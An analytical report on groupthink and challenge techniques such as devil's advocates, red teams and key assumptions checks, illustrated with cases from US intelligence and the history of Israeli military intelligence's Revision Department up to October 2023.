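# Devil's advocates, red teams and key assumptions checks, and their use on the US–China AI race

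## Groupthink and the techniques meant to counter it

Devil's advocates, red teams and key assumptions checks are formal ways of making a group examine a belief that it would otherwise take for granted. Intelligence agencies and armed forces use them most, and tend to become more interested in them after a failure in which almost everyone relied on the same wrong premise. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a guide to such techniques for analysts, lists several of these premises. American analysts assumed in 1941 that Japan would avoid all-out war, and in 1950 that China would not send troops across the Yalu River into Korea. The assumption in 1973 was that the Arab states lacked the coordination for a surprise attack on Israel, and in 2003 that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Experienced analysts may be more prone to such errors, because their existing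 picture of the world has served them well before.

The same techniques could test the race narrative, a common belief in debates about artificial intelligence. According to this narrative, the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and whichever country builds it first will gain a lasting advantage over the other. The techniques could also test the opposite view, that no such race exists.

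### What Janis meant by groupthink

The writer William H. Whyte used the word "groupthink" in the 1950s to criticise American management, according to *Groupthink*, a Montgomery College textbook chapter. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis coined it again some twenty years later, modelling it on George Orwell's "doublethink", and gave it its current meaning.

In *Groupthink*, Janis asked how advisers as able as Dean Rusk and Robert McNamara could have gone along with the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed landing of Cuban exiles in 1961. He also studied the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and the escalation in Vietnam. He defined groupthink as the way members of a cohesive group think when their wish for agreement overrides a realistic appraisal of the alternatives.

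Groupthink differs from individual biases, which a person can have while working alone. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) names several that are common among analysts. Confirmation bias is looking for evidence that fits what one already thinks. Anchoring is staying close to the first important piece of information. Mirror-imaging is assuming that a rival reasons as one does and wants the same things.

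Janis thought that explanations of this sort were incomplete, and the Bay of Pigs meetings show why. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., then an adviser to President Kennedy, put strong objections in a memorandum but raised only a few timid questions in the meetings. Kennedy was probably the most sceptical person present, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately instead of asking who shared it. At the most important meeting, he called for votes but skipped Schlesinger. Secretary of State Rusk did not pass on objections from three officials outside the group. The consensus was partly an illusion, because Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara had very different assumptions about the plan. Training each of these men against confirmation bias would probably have helped little, because the doubts already existed.

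Groupthink also differs from ordinary agreement. People often agree because the evidence points one way, and Janis believed that a group with clear roles and a tradition of critical inquiry probably makes better decisions than any of its members would alone. He distinguished groupthink from the silence of people who fear punishment, too. Members of a close group feel accepted, so they have less reason to fear reprisal. They suppress their doubts unintentionally, because they have absorbed the norm of sticking together and have come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. A member could therefore honestly say that he feels free to speak, even while he is suppressing doubts.

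Janis listed eight symptoms:

- an illusion of invulnerability
- shared rationalisations that explain warnings away
- unquestioned belief in the group's own morality
- stereotyped views of the enemy
- direct pressure on anyone who doubts
- self-censorship
- an illusion of unanimity
- "mindguards", members who take it on themselves to shield the group from unwelcome information

The fourth matters most for judgments about a rival. Before Pearl Harbor, Admiral Kimmel's group in Hawaii convinced themselves that Japan would never dare to attack in full force, because its leaders would see that the United States would surely win the resulting war. Nobody in the group tried to see the situation from those leaders' point of view.

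Psychologists dispute Janis's model. Simply Psychology, for example, reports that a test on the Challenger space shuttle disaster found several of the symptoms but not the cohesiveness he had predicted. Intelligence agencies use the word "groupthink" more loosely. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) uses it to mean that a team converges too early on one hypothesis and then looks for data to confirm it.

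Janis took many of his nine remedies from two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy handled the missile crisis with essentially the same advisers as the Bay of Pigs, but he had changed how they worked. The sixth remedy is to have at least one member play devil's advocate whenever the group weighs its options, challenging the majority's case as a good lawyer would. The seventh is to spend a sizeable block of time, perhaps a whole session, on a rival's warning signals and to write alternative scenarios of what the rival intends.

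Most of Janis's other remedies concern the leader and the make-up of the group. The leader should avoid stating a preference at the start, accept criticism of his judgments and tell every member to act as a critic. Members should discuss the group's thinking with trusted colleagues, and outside experts should challenge it. Separate groups under different leaders should work on the same question, and the main group should sometimes split up, then meet again to argue out the differences. After reaching a preliminary consensus, members should hold a "second-chance" meeting to raise remaining doubts. An organisation that appoints a devil's advocate but doesn't change how its leader behaves follows only a small part of this advice. Janis expected his remedies to cause bad feeling, a greater risk of leaks, and long debates when a crisis needs a quick answer.

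### The techniques and what each should repair

Analysts call many of these methods structured analytic techniques, meaning written, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible so that others can test it. The CIA describes twelve in three groups: diagnostic techniques for exposing assumptions and gaps, contrarian techniques for challenging the current view, and imaginative techniques for finding possibilities that analysts have missed. American agencies expanded their use of these techniques after misjudging Iraq's weapons programs, but Artner and colleagues found that the agencies made little effort to measure whether analysis improved.

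The key assumptions check is a diagnostic technique in which analysts list the premises behind a judgment and rate how well the evidence supports each one. It is meant to expose premises so familiar that nobody states them any more.

A devil's advocate is a person or office assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whatever their own opinion. The advocate sets out the main judgment with its assumptions and evidence, then builds the best possible case for another explanation. *Devil's Advocacy*, a summary of the CIA's method, recommends this for questions on which a mistake would have serious consequences and for groups that have worked on one issue for a long time. It also recommends the method to managers who want to reaffirm their group's confidence. That use is more doubtful, because such a manager hopes the advocate will lose. Psychologists use the term "authentic dissent" for cases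 where the dissenter really holds the minority view, and they have run experiments to test whether an assigned advocate can replace an authentic dissenter.

Competitive analysis goes further than a single devil's advocate. Two teams receive the same evidence and write rival assessments, each from its own assumptions. The best-known case is the 1976 Team A/Team B exercise on Soviet forces. The method is meant to fix a problem that arises when only one office interprets the evidence: readers never see how much of the conclusion came from the evidence and how much from the office's assumptions.

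Analysis of competing hypotheses is meant to stop analysts from settling on the first plausible explanation. They first write down a full set of rival explanations. They draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and mark every item as consistent, inconsistent or neutral. They favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Counting supporting evidence instead would mislead them, because an item that fits every hypothesis does not help them choose one. The CIA's example is the sarin attack in Tokyo in March 1995, with four hypotheses about the group responsible: an eccentric cult, a terrorist group, a political movement or a criminal gang.

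The National Research Council objected that the matrix leaves out how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with, and that the marks can hide how little an item of evidence proves. In an invented example, analysts see a 10 per cent chance that a country plans to attack its neighbour and a 90 per cent chance that it hopes to prevent a war. They put the probability that it will recall its diplomats at 80 per cent if it plans to attack and 60 per cent if it hopes to prevent a war. The country then recalls them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by the ratio of 80 to 60. This gives odds of 4 to 27, or about a 13 per cent chance that the country plans to attack, so the recall has barely changed the estimate. Analysts would mark the recall as "consistent" under both hypotheses in the matrix, which would not show the starting odds.

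In a premortem, the members of a group imagine, before committing to a plan, that it has already failed, and each writes down why. This should correct overconfidence, and it also gives people with doubts a respectable reason to voice them. In the CIA's similar "What if?" analysis, analysts assume that an unexpected event has occurred and work out how it could have happened.

In adversarial collaboration, a technique from research, opponents in a dispute design a study together and agree beforehand on what evidence would count for each side. They look for a crux, a question whose answer would move the two sides closer together. This should repair debates in which each camp runs its own studies and explains away the other's. An organisation commissions a counter-report to make or test the best case against its own assessment. The leadership can answer the written argument point by point, whereas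 an objection raised in a meeting can be forgotten.

| Technique | Who does the work | What they are given | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | The analysts themselves | Their own current judgment | A rated list of premises |
| Devil's advocate | An assigned person or office | The prevailing view and its evidence | The best case for another view |
| Red team | A separate group | A plan or judgment, or a rival's position | Faults in the plan, or the rival's likely moves |
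| Competitive analysis | Two teams | The same evidence | Two rival assessments |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | An analyst or small team | All the hypotheses and the evidence | A matrix showing the evidence against each hypothesis |
| Premortem | The people who made the plan | The plan and an imagined failure | Possible causes of failure |
| Adversarial collaboration | Opponents in a dispute | A question on which they disagree | A joint study with agreed tests |
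| Counter-report | Authors whom the organisation commissions | The organisation's own assessment | A written case against it, or a test of that case |

### Two meanings of "red team"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red team as one formed to subject an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge. It distinguishes this from a red cell, whose members take the viewpoint of an adversary or another important party. American usage is less consistent, and the CIA's "red team analysis" is what the Ministry calls the work of a red cell. This report uses "red team" for both. Having outsiders challenge a plan is meant to offset the planners' attachment to it, while having people reason from the adversary's viewpoint is meant to correct mirror-imaging.

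Formal red teams take time and staff, so the UK Ministry of Defence now puts more emphasis on a "red team mindset", in which ordinary teams use quick techniques every day. In one technique, everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and the most senior people speak last. This approach is quicker and needs fewer staff, but it doesn't separate the people who made the plan from the people who attack it.

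In AI companies, "red team" usually refers to people who attack a model. They write prompts meant to make it give dangerous instructions, reveal private data or ignore its safeguards, and developers then try to fix the problems they find. A red team for strategy would attack the reasoning behind a decision, such as a company's argument that it must build a system quickly because a rival will build it otherwise. A company can test its models thoroughly without ever testing its strategy this way. Below, "red team" on its own means people who attack plans and reasoning.

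### The key assumptions check, step by step

The CIA divides the key assumptions check into four steps. First, analysts write down their current judgment where everyone can see it. Second, they list all the premises, stated and unstated, that must be true for the judgment to hold. People who describe a US–China AI race, for example, openly say that China is racing, but they usually leave unstated the premise that its leaders mean the same thing by AGI as Americans do. Third, the analysts challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions. Finally, they narrow the list to the premises the judgment cannot do without and note what information would overturn each one.

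In the third step, analysts can ask how confident they are in the premise and why, whether it may have been true in the past but is less so now, and whether the judgment would change much if it proved wrong. They can leave a doubtful premise for later if the judgment does not depend on it.

The CIA's example is the sniper who terrorised the Washington area in 2002. Police worked at first on the assumption that they wanted a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. An online summary of the technique, *Key Assumptions Check*, breaks this profile into five premises:

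| Premise | How well it stood up |
|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely, not certain |
| He acts alone | Highly likely, not certain |
| He is white | Likely, but risky as a reason to rule out others |
| He has military training | Possible, but too weak to exclude untrained suspects |
| He drives a white van | A credible witness, but more than 70,000 such vans in the suburbs |

The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice, in a blue Chevrolet Caprice. Three of the five premises were false, and together they had led police to look for the wrong people and the wrong vehicle. The number of registered vans is the most useful entry in the table, because police could have looked it up at the time and seen that the clue narrowed the search very little, even if the witness was right. The other ratings should be read with some caution, because the CIA published the example years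 after the arrests, when the false premises were already known.

A key assumptions check takes an hour or two, and analysts can repeat it. The US Army's *RT Handbook v6* recommends doing one at the start of a project and again just before the analysts finish. Devil's advocacy is used late, to challenge a firm consensus that nobody has seriously questioned in some time.

The four steps do not include a fixed scale, but *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping* describes a version in which the team rates each premise as supported, supported with caveats, or unsupported. An unsupported premise stays on the list as a key uncertainty, since a lack of evidence for it does not make it false. A premise with a good rating can still be false. In the sniper case, "He acts alone" was among the strongest premises, but police who rated it "supported with caveats" would still have had to keep investigating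 reports of two men.

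## Israel's Revision Department from 1974 to 2022

Israeli military intelligence has kept a permanent devil's advocate office for about fifty years. The office had unusually wide powers, and some of its challenges proved right, so its history shows what happens after someone raises a good objection.

### The failure of October 1973

In 1973 the Military Intelligence Directorate, known by its Hebrew acronym AMAN, relied on the theory that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the conception". When Egyptian troops massed along the Suez Canal in late September, AMAN's analysts took the build-up for an exercise. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

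Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Southern Command, had written on 1 and 3 October that the exercise might be a cover for war. His superior left the warnings out of the command's reports because they contradicted the view at headquarters. AMAN's director learned of them only months after the war.

The government then appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The commission wanted other bodies to compete with AMAN's assessments, and it proposed that the prime minister have an intelligence adviser. According to *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007), the adviser's post never became established because the intelligence agencies threatened to isolate anyone who took it and prime ministers did not want a go-between. The Mossad, the Foreign Ministry, the Shin Bet security service and the army's regional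 commands did gain analysts who competed with AMAN.

Sources differ on whether the commission also proposed the devil's advocate office. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, a Hebrew history of the office, count it among the results of the war and of the commission's conclusions. (This Siman-Tov is David, not the lieutenant of 1973.) But in its published recommendations, the commission asked for rival assessments and room for dissenting analysts, not for such an office. AMAN set it up in 1974 as its own reform, in the spirit of the commission's aims. Kuperwasser, who headed AMAN's Research Division until June 2006, likewise describes the adviser as the commission's proposal and the office as one of AMAN's own tools.

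### What the department could do

The Revision Department, also translated as Control Department, began with two officers. In a 1975 founding document, AMAN told them, in essence, to re-examine the Research Division's assessments and argue for other readings of the evidence. From 1983 the department reported directly to AMAN's director, so it no longer answered to the people it criticised. Its head could choose subjects, see raw intelligence and write to national leaders. According to Kuperwasser, the officers also wrote papers on sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Tamir Hayman, who directed AMAN from 2018 to 2021, later turned the department into a civilian body.

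Israel's Revision Department chooses which assessments to challenge. It has no rule that a "tenth man" must disagree whenever nine advisers agree, a legend that the film *World War Z* spread.

Its best-known product is the *ipcha mistabra* paper, named after an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more reasonable". These papers are rare, a handful a year among many dozens of other documents. Sternberg and colleagues distinguish four ways in which the department has challenged AMAN's assessments:

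| Approach | Relation to AMAN's argument | Product | Main quality needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ipcha mistabra* | The opposite argument | A complete thesis | Creativity and imagination |
| Shadow | A parallel argument from the same intelligence | A complete thesis | Rigour |
| Alternative thinking | A different argument, often about a neglected question | A complete thesis | Creativity and imagination |
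| Peer review | A closer look at the existing argument | A list of strengths, weaknesses and unclear points | Rigour |

The most important difference for a reader is between *ipcha mistabra* papers and shadow papers. If AMAN judges that Hamas does not intend to start a round of fighting next summer, the writer of an *ipcha mistabra* paper has to argue that Hamas does intend to, and leaves out anything that contradicts that argument. A shadow paper gives the department's sincere opinion after weighing all the evidence. A prime minister who mistook an *ipcha mistabra* paper for a shadow paper would badly misjudge how worried the department was.

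Every *ipcha mistabra* paper must open with a short statement of the view it attacks, which is often hard to write. Sternberg and colleagues give the example of an assessment that the likelihood of war has risen because of the risk of miscalculation. The reader can't tell from this whether war is now likely. If war comes, the analysts were right, and if it doesn't, they can say their warning helped prevent it. A challenger has to turn such an assessment into a claim that could be false before arguing with it.

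### The withdrawal from Lebanon

In the late 1990s Israel still held a strip of southern Lebanon as a buffer against Hezbollah, the Shiite militia backed by Iran and Syria, and was losing soldiers there. AMAN expected that withdrawing without Syria's consent would lead to more attacks, now on Israel itself.

Colonel Shmuel Even, then head of the Revision Department, predicted in an *ipcha mistabra* paper of 27 March 1998 that attacks on Israel would fall significantly, at least for the next few years. He believed the argument, although the format did not require him to. He had no secret source and reasoned from each party's interests. Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon had wanted Israel out for years and would not risk bringing the Israeli army back. Hezbollah's supporters in the south wanted to rebuild after a long war. Syria would expect Israel to retaliate on Syrian soil for attacks inside Israel,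 and it hoped Washington would stop seeing it as a sponsor of terrorism.

AMAN's leaders discussed the paper in a series of meetings and kept their view. A second paper, in May 1999, dropped the caution about timing and predicted that Hezbollah would not act against the northern border after a withdrawal. Colonel Shlomo Kashi, who took over the department that November, made much the same forecast for a different reason. He thought Hezbollah did not want Israel to leave, because the occupation justified its weapons in the eyes of the Lebanese. When Hezbollah stepped up its attacks in May 2000, AMAN said the group wanted to be seen driving Israel out. Kashi replied that it was trying to delay or prevent the withdrawal, but nobody answered him.

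In February 2000, the Research Division also commissioned an *ipcha mistabra* paper from one of its own officers, Captain Liat Levy. She too argued that Hezbollah would refrain from terrorism after a withdrawal. When AMAN's director asked what she really thought, she said she expected a few attacks rather than complete calm. The division's leaders considered her paper seriously but again changed nothing.

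Prime Minister Ehud Barak's office was more receptive to the department's work. Barak's military secretary told the department that its papers helped Barak in his discussions, according to a chapter that Kashi, Even and their former colleague Victor Israel wrote for the 2023 book. But Barak had told the army's chief of staff that he would leave Lebanon by July 2000 with or without a Syrian agreement, so the papers probably supported a decision he had already made.

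Israel withdrew in May 2000, and attacks along the border fell. Hezbollah concentrated on a small disputed area, where it abducted soldiers that October. Another abduction in July 2006 led to a war. The qualified forecast of 1998 therefore held up, but the unqualified one of 1999 did not. Yossi Baidatz, a later head of the Research Division, has called this the department's greatest success. But the calm is not enough to establish whether Even or Kashi understood Hezbollah correctly, because they gave nearly opposite explanations of what it wanted.

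### Hamas's election victory and the missile that hit the *Hanit*

Before the Palestinian election of January 2006, AMAN expected Fatah, which had run the Palestinian Authority since its creation, to win. The Revision Department warned that the Islamist movement Hamas could win, and Hamas took 74 of the 132 seats. The result still surprised Israel's leaders, and there is little sign that the warning led anyone to prepare for it.

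The case of the C-802 anti-ship missile shows more clearly how a challenge can get lost. In April 2003 Kashi was teaching a course for naval intelligence officers and wanted to show them how to start from a hypothesis instead of from the reports on their desks. They chose to examine whether Hezbollah had weapons designed for use against the Israeli navy. The accepted answer was that it had nothing better than unguided artillery, because nobody knew of any reports to the contrary.

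Kashi asked whether Iran had such weapons to give. The students said that it made shore-to-sea missiles. He asked whether Iran would refuse to supply them, and they thought it would not, because it had already given Hezbollah rockets with a range of 250 kilometres. When he asked whether Hezbollah might turn them down, the students laughed. So Israel had either failed to collect the evidence or misread evidence it already had. Kashi went back to his office, searched the files and found several reports that Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles. Some of the reports pointed to the C-802.

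He wrote to the navy's intelligence researchers the next day and received no answer. He did not write again, though he checked every month for new information and found none. Naval intelligence had drafted a reply in July 2003 but never sent it. In it, the researchers wrote that they knew the reports, and that Iran had no reason to give such a sophisticated missile to a terrorist organisation. Eyal Pascovich (2018), in an article on the department in *Intelligence and National Security*, dates the warning to shortly before the 2006 war, but the draft reply makes 2003 more convincing.

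On the morning of 14 July 2006, two days into the war, the head of naval intelligence asked his staff whether Hezbollah could threaten Israeli ships. Most said no. A lieutenant colonel disagreed, but offered little more than a gut feeling. That evening Hezbollah fired missiles at the navy. One stuck on its launcher. A ship's electronic defences diverted another, which sank a merchant vessel with an Egyptian crew. A third hit the *Hanit*, one of Israel's most advanced warships, and killed four of its crew.

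At the inquiry, the naval team blamed a lack of intelligence. Kashi, who had heard of the meeting by chance, told them about his letter, and the chief of staff ordered the intelligence part of the inquiry redone. The letter had more effect after the attack than in the three years before it. Kashi and his co-authors accept some of the blame, concluding that the department should have kept asking what the navy had done with its warning.

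### Misses and unanswered papers

The department missed one of the most important discoveries of the period. In January 2006, an AMAN major, named in the book only as Y., suggested in writing that Syria was building a nuclear reactor near Deir ez-Zor. In a November 2006 paper, the department wrote that Syria's nuclear work was at an early stage, limited to research and development. Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor in September 2007.

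Y. worked in the branch that studied nuclear programmes full-time, which a small office covering every subject could not do. Still, the tradition of devil's advocacy helped him. He was afraid of looking ridiculous, so he called his paper a basis for brainstorming, set the rival theory beside his own and presented the whole as a kind of *ipcha mistabra*. This let him express a sincere view in a form that readers associated with assigned argument. He also recommended searching aerial and satellite images for suspicious buildings near the river, and analysts identified the right one in July.

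Since 2008 the Research Division has had to answer every *ipcha mistabra* paper in writing, and AMAN's director or the head of the division has had to chair a discussion of it. In one such paper, in August 2010, the department argued that Egypt's security establishment opposed a handover from President Hosni Mubarak to a chosen heir, and that public anger was building under the regime's pressure. The division circulated no answer, and the required discussion did not take place. The head of the section responsible for Egypt did invite the department to present the paper on 17 January 2011, eight days before the revolution began. When asked for their own opinion, the department's officers said that an orderly succession was still likely, but that the risk of mass protest was higher than the section believed.

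The officers' private answer was probably more useful than the paper, because it compared the risk with the accepted estimate. An *ipcha mistabra* paper gives readers a complete alternative but no indication of how likely it is.

In June 2011, the division judged that Syrian President Bashar al-Assad's regime would probably fall, while the department expected it to survive. Assad stayed in power until December 2024, with help from Russia and Iran. The former officers admit that the department's forecast was right, but not necessarily for the right reasons.

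### How often a challenger needs to be right

Critics of the department object that it has been wrong more often than right. Its former heads reply that they would judge it by its influence on how senior officers think, not by how often it is right. If a handful of officers could forecast better than the whole Research Division, they point out, AMAN should replace the division with them. The department exists to draw attention to exceptions and to warn of serious failures, and it costs so little that a few successes would justify it.

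The department has not done well by that test either. Even and colleagues, who are former officers of the department, concede that it was far better at analysis than at persuasion, and that it rarely changed an intelligence assessment or army policy. Kuperwasser is more favourable, and says that analysts respected the officers and seriously considered their conclusions. The former officers' account deserves more weight, because they had little reason to play down their own influence, while Kuperwasser had run the division that the department criticised.

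The argument about cost is sound, within limits. A warning justifies a precaution when the probability that the warning is right, multiplied by the loss the precaution would avoid, is greater than the precaution's cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a challenger warns of an anti-ship missile and has a 10 per cent chance of being right. If the missile exists, an attack on an unprepared ship would cause $500 million of damage, counting lives as well as equipment. The navy could prevent this by keeping its ships' defences on and sailing further from the coast, which would cost $5 million.

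The expected saving is 10 per cent of 500 million, or 50 million, which is ten times the cost, so the navy should act even though the warning is probably wrong. Since the precaution costs 5 million, or 1 per cent of 500 million, the navy should act on any warning with more than a 1 per cent chance of being right. If the only effective precaution were to keep the fleet in port, at a cost of 200 million, a warning would need more than a 40 per cent chance of being right, so the navy should ignore this one.

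The result depends on the 10 per cent probability, which a devil's advocate may not be able to establish. An officer assigned to argue the opposite would write a paper whether or not the danger was real, so only the paper's evidence can raise the probability. Kashi's 2003 letter was different because nobody had assigned him to write it and he had found actual reports. The calculation can also make a wild guess seem worth acting on if the imagined loss is large enough.

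False alarms also make people stop listening to warnings. Israel raised its readiness for war in the spring of 1973, against the advice of AMAN's director, and no attack came. This made his reassurances more credible in October.

The same invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose the challenger gives ten such warnings, and only the last is right. If the navy acts on all of them, it spends 50 million and saves 500 million, a gain of 450 million. Suppose instead that the navy is certain to act on the first warning, but each false alarm makes it a tenth less likely to act on the next. The chance that it acts on the tenth warning is then only about 39 per cent. The expected saving falls to about 194 million and the expected cost of the precautions to about 33 million, leaving an expected gain of about 161 million, roughly a third of the original. A challenger can limit this damage by giving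 fewer warnings, attaching a probability to each and recommending the cheapest precaution that would work.

### Dependence on the director

The department's influence has varied with AMAN's director. Sternberg and colleagues divide its history into four periods, and changes in its structure partly reflected how much each director valued it. *Intelligence Supervision*, a 2024 review of their book by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), reports their finding that the department works better when the director trusts its head. Relations with the head of the Research Division also matter.

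This finding is the judgment of people close to AMAN and isn't based on measurement. Sternberg and colleagues interviewed former department heads and other senior intelligence officers, and AMAN's director wrote an introduction to the book. The causation could also run the other way, since a director may come to trust a department head whose papers have proved useful. But the cases support the finding in one respect. Even and Kashi had direct access to AMAN's leaders, who listened and were free to reject what they heard. In 2010 AMAN's director had asked for the paper on Egypt, and the division still failed to answer it.

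Trust also affects how the department makes its case. Its officers can gather tips informally and publish an attack on an assessment without warning, which gets attention but may get them excluded from the meetings where analysts form their views. Or they can show analysts their findings first and work with them on problems. This makes criticism easier to accept, but it exposes a very small office to the influence of a much larger one. Sternberg and colleagues recommend a middle course. They also warn that criticising one subject too often makes analysts doubt the department's objectivity, and that publishing too little lets them forget it exists.

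A civilian head has no military promotion to lose, which may make it easier to contradict generals. The change did not give the department power to make them act, and the department still lacked that power when it sent its warnings in the weeks before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

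## The Revision Department's warnings before 7 October 2023

On 21 September 2023, the head of the Revision Department sent Israel's military and political leaders a note disputing AMAN's view that Hamas wanted quiet in the Gaza Strip. He sent another on 26 September and made the same argument that day in a talk at AMAN's annual strategic assessment session. On 27 September he repeated it in a weekly debate before AMAN's director, Major General Aharon Haliva. Ten days later, Hamas-led attackers from Gaza killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

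### What the department's head argued

He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because it saw two developments changing its strategic position. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. He reasoned from Hamas's interests, much as Colonel Even had reasoned from Hezbollah's in 1998.

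He did not give a date or predict a mass raid. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, cites an Israeli headline in which he recalls imagining "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". That was close to what officials already accepted. On 31 August, Israel's National Security Council had said in a travel advisory that Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, were more motivated to kidnap Israelis.

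This account of the warnings is his own. He gave it in a letter of 3 December 2023, eight weeks after the attack, and Channel 12 television reported the letter in January, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He is unlikely to have invented the notes, since he wrote that they went to all the senior decision-makers, any of whom could have contradicted him. But hindsight may have affected which parts of his argument he stressed. In *The Perfect Storm*, a Hebrew essay on the failure, Kuperwasser (2025) wrote that it was not known whether the department had published any dissenting view on Hamas, and that if it had, it had influenced nobody.

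### What AMAN believed and what it already had

The army published its own inquiry into the intelligence failure in February 2025. The inquiry found that defence and political leaders had misjudged Hamas for at least a decade, The Jerusalem Post reported. They believed that heavy losses in four rounds of fighting between 2008 and 2021 had deterred Hamas from another large war. Hamas had stayed out when Islamic Jihad fought Israel in August 2022 and May 2023. Gaza also earned money from residents who worked in Israel, and a new barrier costing more than a billion dollars ran along the border. Southern Command, which was responsible for Gaza, planned for a worst case of several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points.

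Much of this evidence was equally consistent with Hamas preparing a surprise attack. A group planning one would also stay out of smaller fights, and Hamas was in fact trying to make Israel feel safe.

AMAN had also known since 2018 of a Hamas plan to overrun the army's Gaza Division and attack nearby communities. It called the plan Jericho Wall, and obtained a more detailed version in the spring of 2022. According to Ynet's April 2026 report *'Jericho Wall'*, most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the forces Hamas hoped to build, not an attack Hamas was about to launch. In July 2022 Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman, then head of the army's Operations Division, ordered preparations for war based on the plan, but Ynet found that no action followed. That November, Southern Command gave a large above-ground assault one page in a summary document of roughly 60 pages,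 and called it a "raid".

Junior staff had evidence that Hamas was practising the plan. In July 2023, a non-commissioned officer known as V. in Unit 8200, AMAN's signals intelligence unit, reported that several battalions of Hamas's elite force were drilling twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli villages. She wrote that they were preparing for the real thing. A lieutenant colonel called the scenario imaginary. *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) singles out a Unit 8200 document about a Hamas exercise, written some weeks before the attack, because it mentioned a plan to take 200 to 250 hostages. Sentries watching the border saw people approach the fence with maps, at first once or twice a week and later almost constantly. A commander threatened one sentry with a court martial if she kept talking about it.

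V. had been warning of a Hamas attack since 2022, but she never said when it would happen, and none had come. AMAN also raised an alarm in April 2023, which officers dismissed as a waste of resources when nothing happened. Israel learned during the war, from captured documents and prisoners, that Hamas had nearly invaded that month, so it would have been wrong to count the April alarm as a failed warning.

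### Why the warnings never met the evidence

The department's head could explain why Hamas might want a confrontation, and V. could describe how it was preparing for one. The head's explanation could have answered officers who thought Hamas was drilling for show, and V.'s description could have answered those who thought it lacked the means to do much.

A hypothetical example shows the value of combining the diplomatic and military evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with a 2 per cent chance of a major attack that autumn, or odds of 1 to 49. The diplomatic changes triple these odds, which alone would raise the chance to about 6 per cent. The drills multiply the odds by five, which alone would raise the chance to about 9 per cent. Together they multiply the odds by 15, for a chance of about 23 per cent. This assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent, which is roughly right when one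 concerns diplomacy and the other military training.

The evidence travelled by separate routes, and most of it did not travel far:

| Evidence | Who had it | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| The September notes | Revision Department | All senior decision-makers, by its head's account |
| Jericho Wall | AMAN, Southern Command and the operations staff | Not to Herzi Halevi, chief of staff from January 2023, until after the attack |
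| V.'s warnings | Unit 8200 | The Gaza Division's intelligence officer; at most a vague version to AMAN's director on 3 October |
| The document on the hostage exercise | Unit 8200 | Junior officers in the Gaza Division |
| Sightings at the fence | Border sentries | Their commanders |

AMAN did have a way for junior staff to reach senior officers. After 1973, when a superior suppressed Lieutenant Siman-Tov's warnings, it required anyone who disagreed with its assessment to write a "different opinion" paper for general circulation. Kuperwasser reports that people hardly ever wrote one, and that nobody issued one before 7 October. V. instead sent her warnings to a short list of recipients. Kuperwasser believes a formal paper would have reached senior officers and obliged them to respond.

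The department could have looked for the evidence itself, as Colonel Kashi had done with the anti-ship missile in 2003, but by 2023 it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. The department's head mentions neither Jericho Wall nor the drills in the passages of the letter that The Times of Israel quotes. At least five other bodies in AMAN, the regional command and the Shin Bet shared responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza, but only one focused on threats along the border. Staff also shared individual reports without context, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, so few people could see a pattern.

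### Why the warnings changed nothing

Kuperwasser writes that the Revision Department's influence had declined over the years, mainly because readers knew it did not necessarily believe the opposite view it presented.

AMAN's handling of another request supports him. About two weeks before the attack, Finkelman, who now led Southern Command, asked AMAN to re-examine its assessment of Hamas. AMAN gave the job to the head of the Research Division's Palestinian section, which was responsible for the assessment, rather than to the Revision Department, which was arguing against it at about that time. The section head saw no reason to change the view that Hamas did not want an escalation.

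But officers dismissed V. and the sentries too, although they were sincere and nobody had assigned them to disagree. They had other disadvantages, since V. was a junior member of a unit that collected intelligence for the Research Division's experts to interpret, and most of the sentries were young female conscripts. Still, their treatment suggests that the department's head would probably have failed even if every reader had known he meant what he wrote.

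The notes may also have been too general to act on. A commander could have accepted that Hamas would soon attempt attacks and kidnappings and still left the same few companies on the border, because Southern Command's worst case already included a larger attack. To justify moving troops, the department would have had to challenge the army's estimate of what Hamas could do as well as what it wanted.

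Israel could have taken less demanding precautions, though. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) describes how Southern Command's intelligence officer warned in May 2023 that Unit 8200 was collecting too little on Gaza, but the gaps remained. The unit had stopped covering Gaza at night and at weekends, and Hamas attacked early on a Saturday. Even a vague warning was a good reason to restore that coverage.

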